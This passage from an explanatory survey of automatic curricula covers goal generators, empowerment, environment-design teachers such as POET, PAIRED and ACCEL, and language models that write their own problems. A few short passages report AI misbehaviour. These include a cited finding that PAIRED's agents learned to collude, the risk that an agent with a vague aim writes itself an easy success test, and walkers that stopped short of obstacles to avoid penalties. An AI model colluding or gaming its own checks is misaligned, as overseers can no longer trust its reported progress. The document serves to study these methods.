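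Florensa and colleagues compared the two approaches on their four-legged robot and found that the agent learned about equally fast with each. That fits the example, since a maze contains unreachable points but no goals that depend mainly on luck. Measuring learning progress also required more attempts, because it compares the policy's success before and after each update.

### When there is no more progress to make

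When an agent chooses goals by learning progress, its goals tend to get harder, even though the method doesn't explicitly favor hard goals, because the agent usually improves on easy ones first. Once it has mastered those, their success rates stop changing, and it moves to goals whose success rates are now changing. In *CURIOUS*, the arm concentrated on increasingly complex kinds of goal in turn.

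If the agent never forgets anything, its progress on a fixed set of goals must eventually shrink towards zero. A success rate cannot go above 1, so the agent's total progress is at most 1 on each goal, or 100 across 100 goals, however long it trains.

The toy model from the previous section shows how quickly this can happen. With difficulty fixed at 0, the success rate p rises by about 0.1 × [p(1 − p)]² per step. This increase is 0.00625 at the start, when p is 50%, and roughly 75 times smaller when p reaches 97%, although the learner's skill is still growing at about a ninth of its original pace. A generator that follows learning progress would stop favoring this task long before the learner stopped improving at it.

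The agent may keep practising after progress runs out, because the selection formula divides each goal's progress by the total, so only relative progress matters. If every goal's progress is exactly zero, the formula becomes 0/0, and the programmer has to supply a default, such as choosing at random. If the coin toss is among the goals, its chance fluctuations may be the only change left, and the agent will then spend most of its practice on it. An agent that forgets one skill while relearning another can also alternate between them indefinitely, with plenty of measured progress but no rise in difficulty.

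### Predicting success on goals the agent has not tried

Estimating progress is manageable for the few kinds of goal in *CURIOUS* but much harder when an agent's goals are sentences, because the number of possible goals can be huge. Regularly retesting every goal takes too long. Updating a goal's success rate only when the agent practises it takes little computation but misses the effect of practising similar goals. Grouping similar goals by hand helps, but someone has to know in advance which ones belong together.

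*MAGELLAN*, from 2025, lets a language-model agent learn these similarities for itself. The system gives the description of a goal to a copy of the agent's language model, and a small network on top predicts the probability of success. Both learn from the outcomes of recent episodes. The system also keeps older versions of the predictor, so it can estimate progress on any goal g, including one that the agent has never attempted:

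progress(g) = | C_now(g) − C_old(g) |

A result on one goal also changes the predictions for goals with similar meanings. The agent chooses some goals purely at random and the rest in proportion to predicted progress. The random share falls from 100% to 20% during training.

The researchers tested *MAGELLAN* in Little-Zoo, a text-based world they designed with hidden families of related goals. They compared it with four other ways of estimating progress, which either retested goals or relied on practice results, each with and without expert-defined groups of goals. The agent learned to achieve every goal with *MAGELLAN*, but not with the older methods when they lacked expert-defined groups. When new goals were added during training, only the agent using *MAGELLAN* mastered them all. The predictor did poorly when its language model was frozen, which suggests that the model's initial representation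 of which goals are alike was not enough.

Predictions can also reduce the work of finding goals of intermediate difficulty. In the grid-world method that Pappalardo published in January 2026, a search policy finds candidate goals for the practising agent, and a network predicts the relative difficulty of each one. The search policy's reward is this predicted difficulty, so it is highest for goals that the agent would always fail. A separate step then selects at random from the candidates with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9, or from all the candidates if none are in that range.

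Unlike the other agents in this section, the practising agent receives no description of its goal and must infer it from its rewards. Pappalardo trained it on self-set goals and then tested it on unseen tasks from a set of 100,000. Within 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many of their goals as either random behaviour or an earlier method that trains an agent in a range of distinct skills. Its average reward on a task also rose with experience, up to threefold by the thirtieth episode. Agents whose candidate goals came from random wandering instead of a trained search improved early but soon levelled off.

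Performance was still improving after 5 billion steps of training on self-set goals, but the agent earned no reward on 60% of the tasks in two of the three test sets, even after adapting. Pappalardo then trained the agent for up to a billion more steps on a fixed group of 2,048 tasks, using the tasks' own rewards. Starting from self-set goals gave better results than the alternatives, but on the two harder sets no method solved 80% of the tasks.

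## Seeking rare goals and inventing new kinds of goal

A goal generator can ignore success rates and favour outcomes that the agent has rarely produced. If a robot arm has pushed its block to the middle of the table a thousand times and to the left edge twice, the generator would choose the left edge, however easy or hard that is to achieve. This expands the agent's *reach*, the range of outcomes it can bring about. Difficulty usually increases too, because an agent tends to produce the easy outcomes first. The growth counts as escalation because the generator favours outcomes that the agent has achieved at least once and uses them as bases for producing new ones.

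### Practising what the agent has rarely done

Drawing goals at random covers a goal space evenly only if someone knows what the space contains. When a robot's goals are camera images, almost every random grid of pixels is an image the camera could never record. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) therefore built new goals from states the robot had already visited.

Their method fits a *density model* to the visited states. This is a learned estimate, q(s), of how common each state s has been. The method then gives each visited state the weight

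w(s) = q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0

and retrains the model on the weighted states. The agent draws its next goals from the retrained model, attempts them, and adds the states it reaches to the record. With α = 0, every weight is 1 and rare states stay rare. With α = −1, the weights cancel out the past frequencies, so all visited states become equally likely goals.

In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) use a simpler rule in a system named MEGA. It draws 100 goals at random from those the agent has achieved, discards any the agent now seems unlikely to reach, and picks the remaining goal with the lowest density.

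An invented example shows how strongly each rule favours rare goals. An agent's world has three regions of equal size, and 80% of the agent's visits have been to the near region, 18% to the middle and 2% to the far one. With α = −0.5, a visit to the near region gets a weight of 0.80^−0.5, or 1.12, and a visit to the far region gets 7.07. Multiplying each region's weight by its share of visits gives 0.89, 0.42 and 0.14, and dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of about 61%, 29% and 10%. If the agent can still reach all three regions, MEGA chooses the far region whenever at least one of the 100 candidates comes from it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

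| Region | Share of past visits | Next goals, Skew-Fit with α = −0.5 | Next goals, Skew-Fit with α = −1 | Next goals, MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 80% | 61% | 33% | 0% |
| Middle | 18% | 29% | 33% | 13% |
| Far | 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |

If the agent always reaches the region it aims for, and Skew-Fit reweights only the latest visits, five rounds at α = −0.5 bring the shares to 35%, 34% and 31%. Pong and colleagues prove that the process converges to a uniform distribution over all valid states, even when nobody knows in advance which states are valid. The proof assumes that the space is finite in size, that the policy has some chance of ending up anywhere in it, and that the agent's outcomes are at least as varied as its goals.

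Reweighting alone cannot add a region that the agent has never visited, because there are no visits to reweight. The agent finds new regions by chance, near the edge of those it has already visited. MEGA encourages this by making the agent act more randomly once it has reached its goal. In a maze, MEGA's goals spread outward from the start in all directions.

A real robot trained with Skew-Fit learned to open a door from camera images alone, with no reward for opening it. It opened the door occasionally after three hours of practice and almost every time after five and a half. Using the same learning method without reweighting, the robot began to open the door only after five hours. In simulation, an arm trained with Skew-Fit lifted a ball a few times and then began to practise lifting it, while under most other methods the rate of lifting hardly changed during training.

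MEGA learned to stack two blocks without demonstrations. It also solved a maze that none of the other goal-choosing rules solved within a million steps using the same learning algorithm. In a second maze, a rule that favoured intermediate difficulty, like GoalGAN's, also reached the destination. Pitis and colleagues think this is because the second maze is essentially one long corridor, so the places the agent rarely visits are largely the ones it finds hard to reach.

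Rarity is a poor guide to usefulness, however. After about 5 million steps, the block-stacking agent got worse. Its table had no walls, and the agent had begun to pursue goals that lay off the table. Pitis and colleagues remark that an unconstrained agent of this kind may start to set unsafe goals. A second version of their system avoids the decline by gradually replacing the agent's own goals with those the researchers want. The chance that it uses a researcher's goal is

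1 / max(D − 3, 1)

where D measures how poorly the agent's past outcomes cover the wanted goals. D is infinite while the two don't overlap, which makes the chance zero. When D is 13 the chance is 10%, and once D falls to 4 or below, the agent practises only the researchers' goals.

### From variety to influence

An agent could set itself very varied goals and fail to reach any of them. Pong and colleagues combine variety and control in a single quantity, the *mutual information* between the goal Z that the agent pursues and the state S where it ends up:

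I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z) is high when the agent's goals are varied. H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains about the agent's goal when you know only where the agent ended up. It is zero when the agent always reaches its goal and each goal has a different outcome.

Suppose the agent in the example now picks each of its three regions equally often, so that H(Z) is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If it always succeeds, I(Z;S) is also 1.585 bits. If it ignores its goal and stays in the near region, the final state carries no information about the goal, and I(Z;S) is 0. If it reliably reaches the near and middle regions but stops in the middle when it aims for the far one, two thirds of its episodes end in the middle. Each of these leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the goal was the middle or far region, so H(Z|S) is 0.667 bits and I(Z;S) is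 0.918 bits.

*Empowerment* is the highest value this quantity can have across all ways of choosing goals. The agent that can't reach the far region does best by dividing its attempts equally between the other two, which gives it an empowerment of 1 bit. Learning to reach the far region raises this to 1.585 bits. These values are the base-2 logarithms of 2 and 3, so empowerment here is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reliably bring about. Pitis and colleagues describe maximizing empowerment as roughly the same as maximizing the size of the achievable goal set. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005 as a measure of an agent's influence over its surroundings, using actions instead of goals.

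In a fixed goal space with N distinguishable outcomes, the variety of the agent's goals and its empowerment can each reach at most log₂ N bits. Each additional bit requires the agent to double the number of outcomes it controls.

Seeking coverage and seeking influence differ when an agent can widen its own options. An agent that seeks only coverage treats making a pickaxe as one more outcome. But a pickaxe also lets the agent mine coal, so an agent that seeks influence has a reason to make one early and keep it. Influence can keep rising as long as new options keep appearing, and so can coverage if the space is unbounded, as with the open table. Whether the growth ends therefore depends more on the size of the world and the goal space than on whether the agent seeks coverage or influence. A later section discusses whether seeking influence is a safety problem.

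### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues measured both quantities over time in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (*PNAS*, November 2026). They used a slightly simplified version of Crafter, a game in which players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. They showed 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 a short video about the controller, then let them play for up to 20 minutes with no objective or score. They also trained reinforcement learning agents for a million steps each, rewarding some for entropy, some for information gain, and some for reaching milestones such as making a tool.

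In every group, the entropy of the visited states rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose at a steady rate. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy could guide an explorer early on, while there are many new states to see, and that empowerment gives a more useful signal later, when the explorer has seen most states but can't yet control them.

The researchers calculated empowerment for single actions in each state, using only what the player had experienced, and then added up the values for all states. They treated the results of untried actions as unpredictable, so the total rises as a player discovers what more actions do. Empowerment in a state with eight possible actions cannot exceed log₂ 8, or 3 bits, so a game with finitely many states has a maximum total. The steady rise therefore doesn't show that influence can grow without limit. The study also doesn't show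 what an agent does when it seeks influence, because the researchers trained none to do so. They thought the calculation would take too much computation at that scale.

The adults explored further than the agents trained on entropy or information gain on all five of the study's exploration scores. The entropy-trained agents did worse than the other trained agents even on entropy. One likely reason is that the researchers measured entropy over a short description of each state (what the player was facing, carrying and gaining), while the agents had to estimate it from a fuller view of the game, where a slightly different arrangement of trees counts as something new. Pitis and colleagues recognize that MEGA has the same weakness, because how rare a goal is depends on how it is described. They suspect that their system worked largely because its designers had supplied good descriptions.

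Children may get some of their descriptions from language. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often ("I need to mine some stuff") also reached more milestones per game, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, and we can't tell whether stating goals helped the children or better players stated more goals.

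### Building new goals out of words

Skew-Fit and MEGA expand the range of goals they pursue, but those goals are always images or positions. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent that extends its set of goals by forming new sentences. As the agent explores, a simulated tutor describes in simple language the interesting things it has done. The agent learns from these descriptions which goals exist and how to tell whether it has met them. It then recombines parts of these sentences. For example, an agent that knows "grasp the red ball", "grasp the blue ball" and "grow the red plant" might set itself the goal "grow the blue plant".

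Nobody has described the new outcome to the agent, so it has to judge its own success by generalizing from the sentences it knows. If it has learned what "blue" and "grow" refer to, it can recognize a blue plant that has grown. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) notes that IMAGINE's designers had the tutor describe outcomes instead of giving instructions because parents teach infants language partly this way.

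IMAGINE's tutor is a program, so in practice the researchers supply both the agent's vocabulary and the choice of which events to describe. The agent can set goals the tutor has not mentioned, but only those it can form by combining the tutor's words.

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues replaced the tutor with ChatGPT. Their agent, LMA3, works in a text-based kitchen with 7 pieces of furniture, 4 tools and 7 ingredients. It starts without any goals and acts at random. After each episode, ChatGPT reads the record and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, which become goals to practise. After 4,000 episodes, ChatGPT also begins to propose goals. It receives the record of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, and combines two to four goals from the list in sequence to make a more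 ambitious one.

ChatGPT also reads the record of the episode and judges whether the agent has succeeded, without writing a reward program. It can therefore assess goals that depend on the order of events, such as bringing the onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher, which a reward based on a single state could not capture.

LMA3 can escalate in a way that IMAGINE cannot, because a combined goal can later serve as a step in another one. Colas and colleagues call its set of possible goals virtually unbounded, since it includes anything that can be expressed in language. The set of goals it could achieve is much smaller, because an episode lasts 25 actions and the agent cannot achieve a goal that needs more, however many steps it has learned to combine.

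LMA3 takes more from people than IMAGINE does. ChatGPT supplies common sense about kitchens, ideas about what someone might want to do in one, and a standard for judging whether they have done it. The researchers add guidance through examples in the prompt. In one variant, they replaced simple examples, such as roasting an onion, with more elaborate or abstract ones, such as using the oven for the second time, to encourage more creative goals.

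### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

An agent that can invent goals freely can also produce endless trivial ones. Pushing a block 10 cm, 11 cm and 12 cm are three different goals, and an agent may improve at each. Learning progress, the measure from the previous section, measures whether practice is working but not whether the skill is worth having. *OMNI* (2023) therefore has a language model judge which learnable tasks are also interesting. Because the model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, OMNI uses it as a stand-in for human taste, which is very hard to define in a formula.

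*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this to tasks that a language model invents, along with the code for their environments. The model cannot process the whole archive of earlier tasks at once, so it receives a small group of related ones when it writes a new task. A check then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting, for instance because it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. Harder tasks have no automatic advantage, so a tower of 21 blocks might fail if the archive already contains a tower of 20.

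A model trained on human writing may still have an incomplete sense of what people find interesting. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) is based on Picbreeder, a system in which people picked images they liked and evolved them a little at a time. Over many generations, many people's choices produced faces, animals and vehicles that nobody had set out to make. When AI agents did the choosing, they did not reproduce this creativity. Sakana AI concludes that current systems still lack some important ingredient, although it isn't clear which.

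### Agents with no task, or only a vague one

In the systems described so far, engineers built the step that produces goals. *Is this machine playing?*, a study from MIT, left that step out. It placed 13 agents based on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. Each island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a ring, and a rock that produced extra cubes when it hit something hard enough. Every hour, the software restored the island and cleared the agent's working context, so the agent kept only the files it had written. Its instructions mentioned no task, but a file described it as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. The researchers also ran five agents without that file to test its effect, but the results below come from agents that had it.

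The agents set themselves many goals, some of which escalated. After one agent mastered a simple game of throwing and catching a cube, it added greater heights, timing rules and more objects, and eventually developed its own forms of juggling. Others climbed back up to beat their height records. One agent failed to reach the island's highest point in its first hour but got there in the second, after discovering that it could stand on the rock to gain height.

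Other agents' goals changed without getting noticeably harder. One agent never stepped onto a platform and drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Another set a record for how high it could throw a block in hour 13, then spent hours 15 to 30 laying out stars, constellations and other patterns. No rule required these agents to choose a harder goal after a success, and often they didn't. The researchers classified the activities but did not measure their absolute difficulty, so the study can't show how common escalation was.

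The agents did become more capable, although the language model never changed. When the researchers later gave them specific tasks, the experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point within an hour, compared with 3.5 for agents new to the island. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower. The improvement came from the agents' notes. After the researchers deleted every mention of making cubes with the rock from one agent's files, the number of five-block towers it built fell from six to two on average. But another agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers removed that note.

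Much of what the agents chose to do, such as playing basketball, bowling, and spelling out a name, has an obvious human source. But six agents also discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the island's designers had not known.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Aspire* whether language models can improve themselves when given the kind of vague aim that people often have, such as becoming a better physicist. This case falls between an assigned task and no task at all. The learner has to interpret the aim, find the gaps in its abilities, decide how to learn, and determine whether it has improved. Earlier work on self-improving models usually began with tasks and measures that people had specified.

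A vague aim has a description but no achievement function, so the agent has to write its own test of success and could appear to improve by writing an easy one. An agent on the MIT island came close to doing this by accident. It celebrated a run of 50 juggling cycles, then checked its records, which its instructions did not require, and found that the cycles had been too quick for the cube to have left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

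## Teachers that build harder environments

Most of the systems described so far change the goals within a fixed world. In *unsupervised environment design*, the learner has a fixed task, such as walking to the end of an obstacle course, while a separate program, the teacher, keeps rebuilding the course. Researchers call each course or maze a *level*. The teacher acts as the goal generator by supplying these levels.

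The learner does not choose its levels, but the process still counts as escalation because the learner's success on earlier levels leads to harder ones. Placing the generator outside the learner affects what kind of agent training produces. As in AMIGo, the rule that favours harder tasks is part of the teacher, which engineers can leave out when they deploy the trained learner.

### POET: courses and walkers in pairs

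*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trained a simulated two-legged walker on courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

POET keeps up to 20 courses at a time and pairs each with its own agent, a small neural network. It begins with flat ground and an untrained agent. Each agent practises on its own course, and at intervals POET creates new courses and moves agents between courses.

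POET creates new courses by *mutation*. Once an agent scores 200 or more, POET may copy its course and randomly change some of the numbers that describe it, for example raising or lowering the maximum stump height by 0.2. POET keeps the new course only if an agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, a rule called the *minimal criterion*. A lower score means the course is still too hard to learn from, and a higher one means it is too easy. POET also favours courses unlike those it has already produced, and it drops the oldest when the list is full.

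In a *transfer*, POET tests the other agents on a course and replaces the course's own agent if one of them does better. About half of these tests led to a replacement. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the crouching agent after the same amount of training.

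The limits of 50 and 300 work like GoalGAN's band of success rates. A walker that scores 349 on flat ground is above the upper limit, so POET would reject another flat course as too easy.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this gradual route was necessary by training new agents directly on each of three hard courses that POET had created and solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The agents had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stop, which avoided the penalty for falling.

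The researchers also tried a simpler curriculum, which started from flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles towards those of a course POET had solved, using as much training as POET had. They graded courses by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. These are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in a standard hard version of the task. The simpler curriculum often solved courses that met one threshold but fell short on those that met two or three. Without transfer, POET never solved a course that met all three.

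These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. POET is not guaranteed to solve a particular course chosen in advance.

### Why a teacher should maximise regret

The limits of 50 and 300 make sense only for this walking task. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a more general measure. The *regret* of a policy π on a level θ is the gap between the best achievable return on that level and the return that the policy gets:

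Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

where U is the expected return and π* is the best policy for that level.

Rewarding the teacher whenever the learner does badly creates a problem, though it might seem simpler. In an invented example with two mazes, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and the learner currently solves the first maze three times in ten.

| Level | Best achievable return | Learner's return | Regret |
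|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a route to the goal | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Maze with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that minimises the learner's reward picks the walled-off maze, where the learner gets 0, over the maze with a route, where it gets 0.3. The learner learns nothing from the walled-off maze. A teacher that maximises regret picks the maze with a route instead. Once the learner masters that maze, its regret there also falls to zero, and the teacher has to find a level that the learner can't yet solve.

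Dennis and colleagues saw this difference in an experiment where an opponent pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They limited the opponent's strength at first and raised the limit over 300 rounds of training. After that, the reward-minimising opponent kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training. The regret-maximising opponent kept the task possible without such a limit.

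### PAIRED's three players

Computing regret requires the best policy for each level, which is rarely available. The system that Dennis and colleagues built, PAIRED, estimates it by training three networks together:

- The *adversary* builds the level. In the maze experiments, it places the walls, the goal and the starting point.
- The *protagonist* is the agent that the researchers want to train.
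- The *antagonist* is a second agent that attempts the same level.

The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. A maze with its goal walled off gives the adversary no reward, because the antagonist and the protagonist both score zero.

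If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary maximizes regret by building the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Suppose the protagonist fails two mazes, and the antagonist earns 0.9 on the short one and 0.5 on the long one. The short maze has higher regret, so the adversary has no reason to build longer mazes until the protagonist has learned the short ones. Similarly, Alice had to find longer tasks once Bob had learned her shortest.

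The routes through the adversary's mazes grew longer during training, and the protagonist learned to solve more complex mazes than agents trained on random or reward-minimising levels. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on two difficult human-designed mazes. PAIRED's protagonist solved them in 40% and 18% of attempts, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained by a reward-minimising teacher. Agents trained on random levels solved neither.

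They also proved that if all the players find their best strategies, the protagonist has the lowest worst-case regret that any policy could have, a property called *minimax regret*. If a single policy can perform optimally on every level, its regret is zero everywhere, and the adversary can't gain anything by building another level.

The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If neither agent can solve a possible maze, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also reports that PAIRED's agents learned to collude.

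### ACCEL: building on earlier levels

An adversary like PAIRED's is hard to train because it is rewarded only after the long series of choices needed to finish a level. A simpler method, *prioritized level replay* (PLR), needs no antagonist. It generates levels at random, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the learner on them. One common estimate, *positive value loss*, is high for levels where the learner got more reward than it predicted. PLR outperformed trained adversaries, but random generation seldom produces a level that suits an advanced learner.

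*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) combined PLR's scoring with mutation in a system called ACCEL. It begins with simple levels, such as empty rooms. After the learner practises on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. It then tests the learner on the edited level and stores that level only if the estimated regret is high. This assumes that small changes to a high-regret level often produce another high-regret level. Because each edit starts from a level that has already passed the test, levels can become more complex over many generations.

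To measure the growth in difficulty, the researchers saved copies of the maze learner after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 training updates, and tested all four on successive generations of one maze. All four could solve the 27th generation, but only the two trained longest did well on the 63rd. Because the saved copies no longer learn, their results are direct evidence that the maze became harder in absolute terms.

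On POET's walking courses, a growing share of ACCEL's stored levels met all three difficulty thresholds. ACCEL has no rule that favours novelty or high parameter values, and it used less than 1% as much simulated experience as POET. Its single agent solved 12% of new courses that met all three thresholds, compared with 1% for an agent trained with PLR.

POET's agents may still do better on their own courses, since each specialises in one fixed layout, while ACCEL's agent must handle them all. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL's agents on new layouts with the same obstacle settings as six of POET's hardest courses, and average success ranged from 0 to 12%.

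### Regret that practice cannot reduce

A regret-maximising teacher works well if high regret means that the learner can improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that this condition can fail when the learner lacks information. In its example, the teacher can choose ordinary mazes or two T-shaped ones. The T-mazes look identical to the learner, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward in a T-maze is 1 for success and −1 for failure, so a learner that guesses averages 0. A policy that always turned the right way for that maze would get 1, so the regret is 1.

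The ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret can't exceed 0.9. The teacher keeps choosing T-mazes, where the learner has nothing left to learn, instead of mazes where the learner could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

A more extreme test used 64 levers, one of them correct. The correct lever gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one gives −1, but both rewards are multiplied by ten when the game hides the answer. A random guess then scores −9.7 on average, while the best return is 10, so regret stays at about 19.7 no matter how long the learner practises. When the game shows the answer, regret is at most 2. The regret-maximising teacher chose games with hidden answers almost exclusively. Its learner met the minimax regret standard but failed even when the correct lever was visible.

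Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy, ReMiDi, which trains in stages. The first stage is ordinary regret-based training. The next stage excludes levels that the learner can't tell apart from those it has already trained on, and leaves its behaviour on the earlier levels unchanged. The teacher then maximises regret over the remaining levels. With ReMiDi, the learner pulled the correct lever every time it was visible, and did no worse than before when it was hidden.

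Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce stagnation. They note that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, one policy could do well on every level. They also suggest that inaccurate regret estimates had made the problem less serious, so it could get worse as the estimates improve.

### Scoring levels by how inconsistently the learner solves them

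In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) showed more clearly how inaccurate the estimates are by testing them in a robot navigation task. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved, and calculated two common estimates of regret for each. One estimate rose slightly with the robot's success rate, although a measure of regret should fall. The other, positive value loss, was so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered often received high scores. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot saw too little of its surroundings to make the accurate reward predictions that both estimates depend on.

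They instead scored levels by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The same quantity governed learning in the toy model. They reasoned that p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement.

Sampling for Learnability tests the learner on a large batch of random levels, typically 5,000, and stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability scores. Training then mixes stored levels with new random ones until the next test. When a single robot navigated, all the methods did about equally well on average, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the levels where each performed worst. It also beat the regret-based methods when four robots shared a map.

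Regret could still be the right target despite this result. Rutherford and colleagues also scored single-robot levels by 1 − p, which is close to true regret when only levels known to be solvable are allowed. With that restriction, the learner did as well as with p(1 − p). Without it, impossible levels scored highest and training went badly. The advantage of p(1 − p) is that it excludes impossible levels without anyone having to identify them.

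The p(1 − p) score applies only to tasks with two outcomes, success and failure, and measuring success rates takes many extra attempts. Like GoalGAN's band, it can also count a task as learnable when the learner succeeds only by luck. A learner that guesses at random in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maximum score of 0.25. The hidden-lever game scores only about 0.015, because a guess is right once in 64 attempts. A teacher that used p(1 − p) would therefore avoid the hidden levers but could still get stuck on the T-mazes.

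### Research in 2026

Researchers now use both kinds of score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses p(1 − p) to select levels. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents it as a workable alternative to regret for driving, where rewards often come only after rare events such as a collision or reaching the destination. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) keeps regret as the target and introduces a new estimate of it that identifies challenging levels better than earlier estimates. The teacher in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) learns partly from synthetic data, so it needs fewer trials with the real learner.

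Language models offer other ways to estimate the best achievable result. In *SPADE* (2026), one model designs environments and writes a short hint for each. Regret is the solver's return with the hint minus its return without it, so the solver with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. *Frontier Learning* (2026) has a model attempt each problem several times. If every attempt fails, regret is zero; otherwise, it is 1 − p, where p is the success rate. One success in eight attempts gives a regret of 0.875, while p(1 − p) gives only 0.11. Both scores are zero for problems the model never solves, but this form of regret favours those it rarely solves.

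In an August 2026 study, Liu and Chen trained along paths of increasingly hard levels, with very different results in two environments. After training, their agent solved 99.4% of 1,000 random mazes with up to 60 blocks, so there was little left to learn in that space. It solved only 11% of 1,000 random walking courses, though this was still more than ACCEL (4%), PLR (2%) or training on random courses (1%).

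Choosing paths at random, one part of Liu and Chen's method, also stalled when they did it throughout training. The gaps in the walking courses widened quickly at first, but training then mostly repeated similar courses. The gaps kept widening when they used estimated regret to decide where to add new paths.

A curriculum can also stall because the learner's network has become worse at learning. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, November 2026) studied this in Kinetix, a collection of physics tasks with varying numbers of shapes, joints and thrusters. In the most complex tasks, PLR kept prioritizing levels the learner rarely solved. Meanwhile, the network's weights grew, and its predictions became worse at distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones.

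The researchers then limited the size of the weights and changed how the network learned to predict rewards, but kept the curriculum rules the same. Performance improved with PLR, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability, without extra experience. They don't claim that growing weights caused the decline, but the result shows that a teacher may still have useful levels to offer when progress stops.

### The hardest level available

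Most of these teachers choose levels from a space that has a hardest level. A maze on a 15-by-15 grid with at most 60 blocks has a finite number of layouts, so there is a maximum route length among the solvable ones. POET and ACCEL limit the walking courses to stumps 5 high, gaps 10 wide, nine stairs and a roughness of 10. In POET, the upper limit on stump height starts at 0.4 when stumps first appear and changes by 0.2 per mutation, so it can reach 5 after 23 increases.

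Wang and colleagues hoped that algorithms like POET would keep creating new abilities without bound, and *Enhanced POET* (2020) pursues the same aim, given enough computation. But Wang and colleagues also state that POET can continue only as long as the space of environments and the available computing power allow. In the walking-course experiments, the learners stopped improving or ran out of training time long before they could handle every course in the space. A better learner could go further, but it would eventually reach the limits the designers had set.

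## Language models that write their own problems, and where the difficulty stops rising

A language model that writes problems as text or code has far more room to increase their difficulty than a teacher limited to mazes and obstacle courses, since it can nearly always write a longer program or a more general theorem. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on problems that the models write themselves. The model writes problems as the *proposer* and attempts them as the *solver*. The proposer is the goal generator, and each goal consists of a problem and a way to check the answer.

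Alice and Bob divided the work in a similar way, but Alice had to carry out each task herself before Bob attempted it. A language model can write a problem that has no answer, or one whose answer nobody knows, so these systems also need a way to tell good problems from bad ones.

### Absolute Zero: problems that a computer can check

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a single language model both to write problems and to solve them. Every problem involves a short Python program, an input, and the program's output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, the input is 4 and the output is 9. In one kind of problem, the solver gets the program and the 4 and must predict the 9. In another, it gets the program and the 9 and must find an input that produces it. In the third, it gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program.

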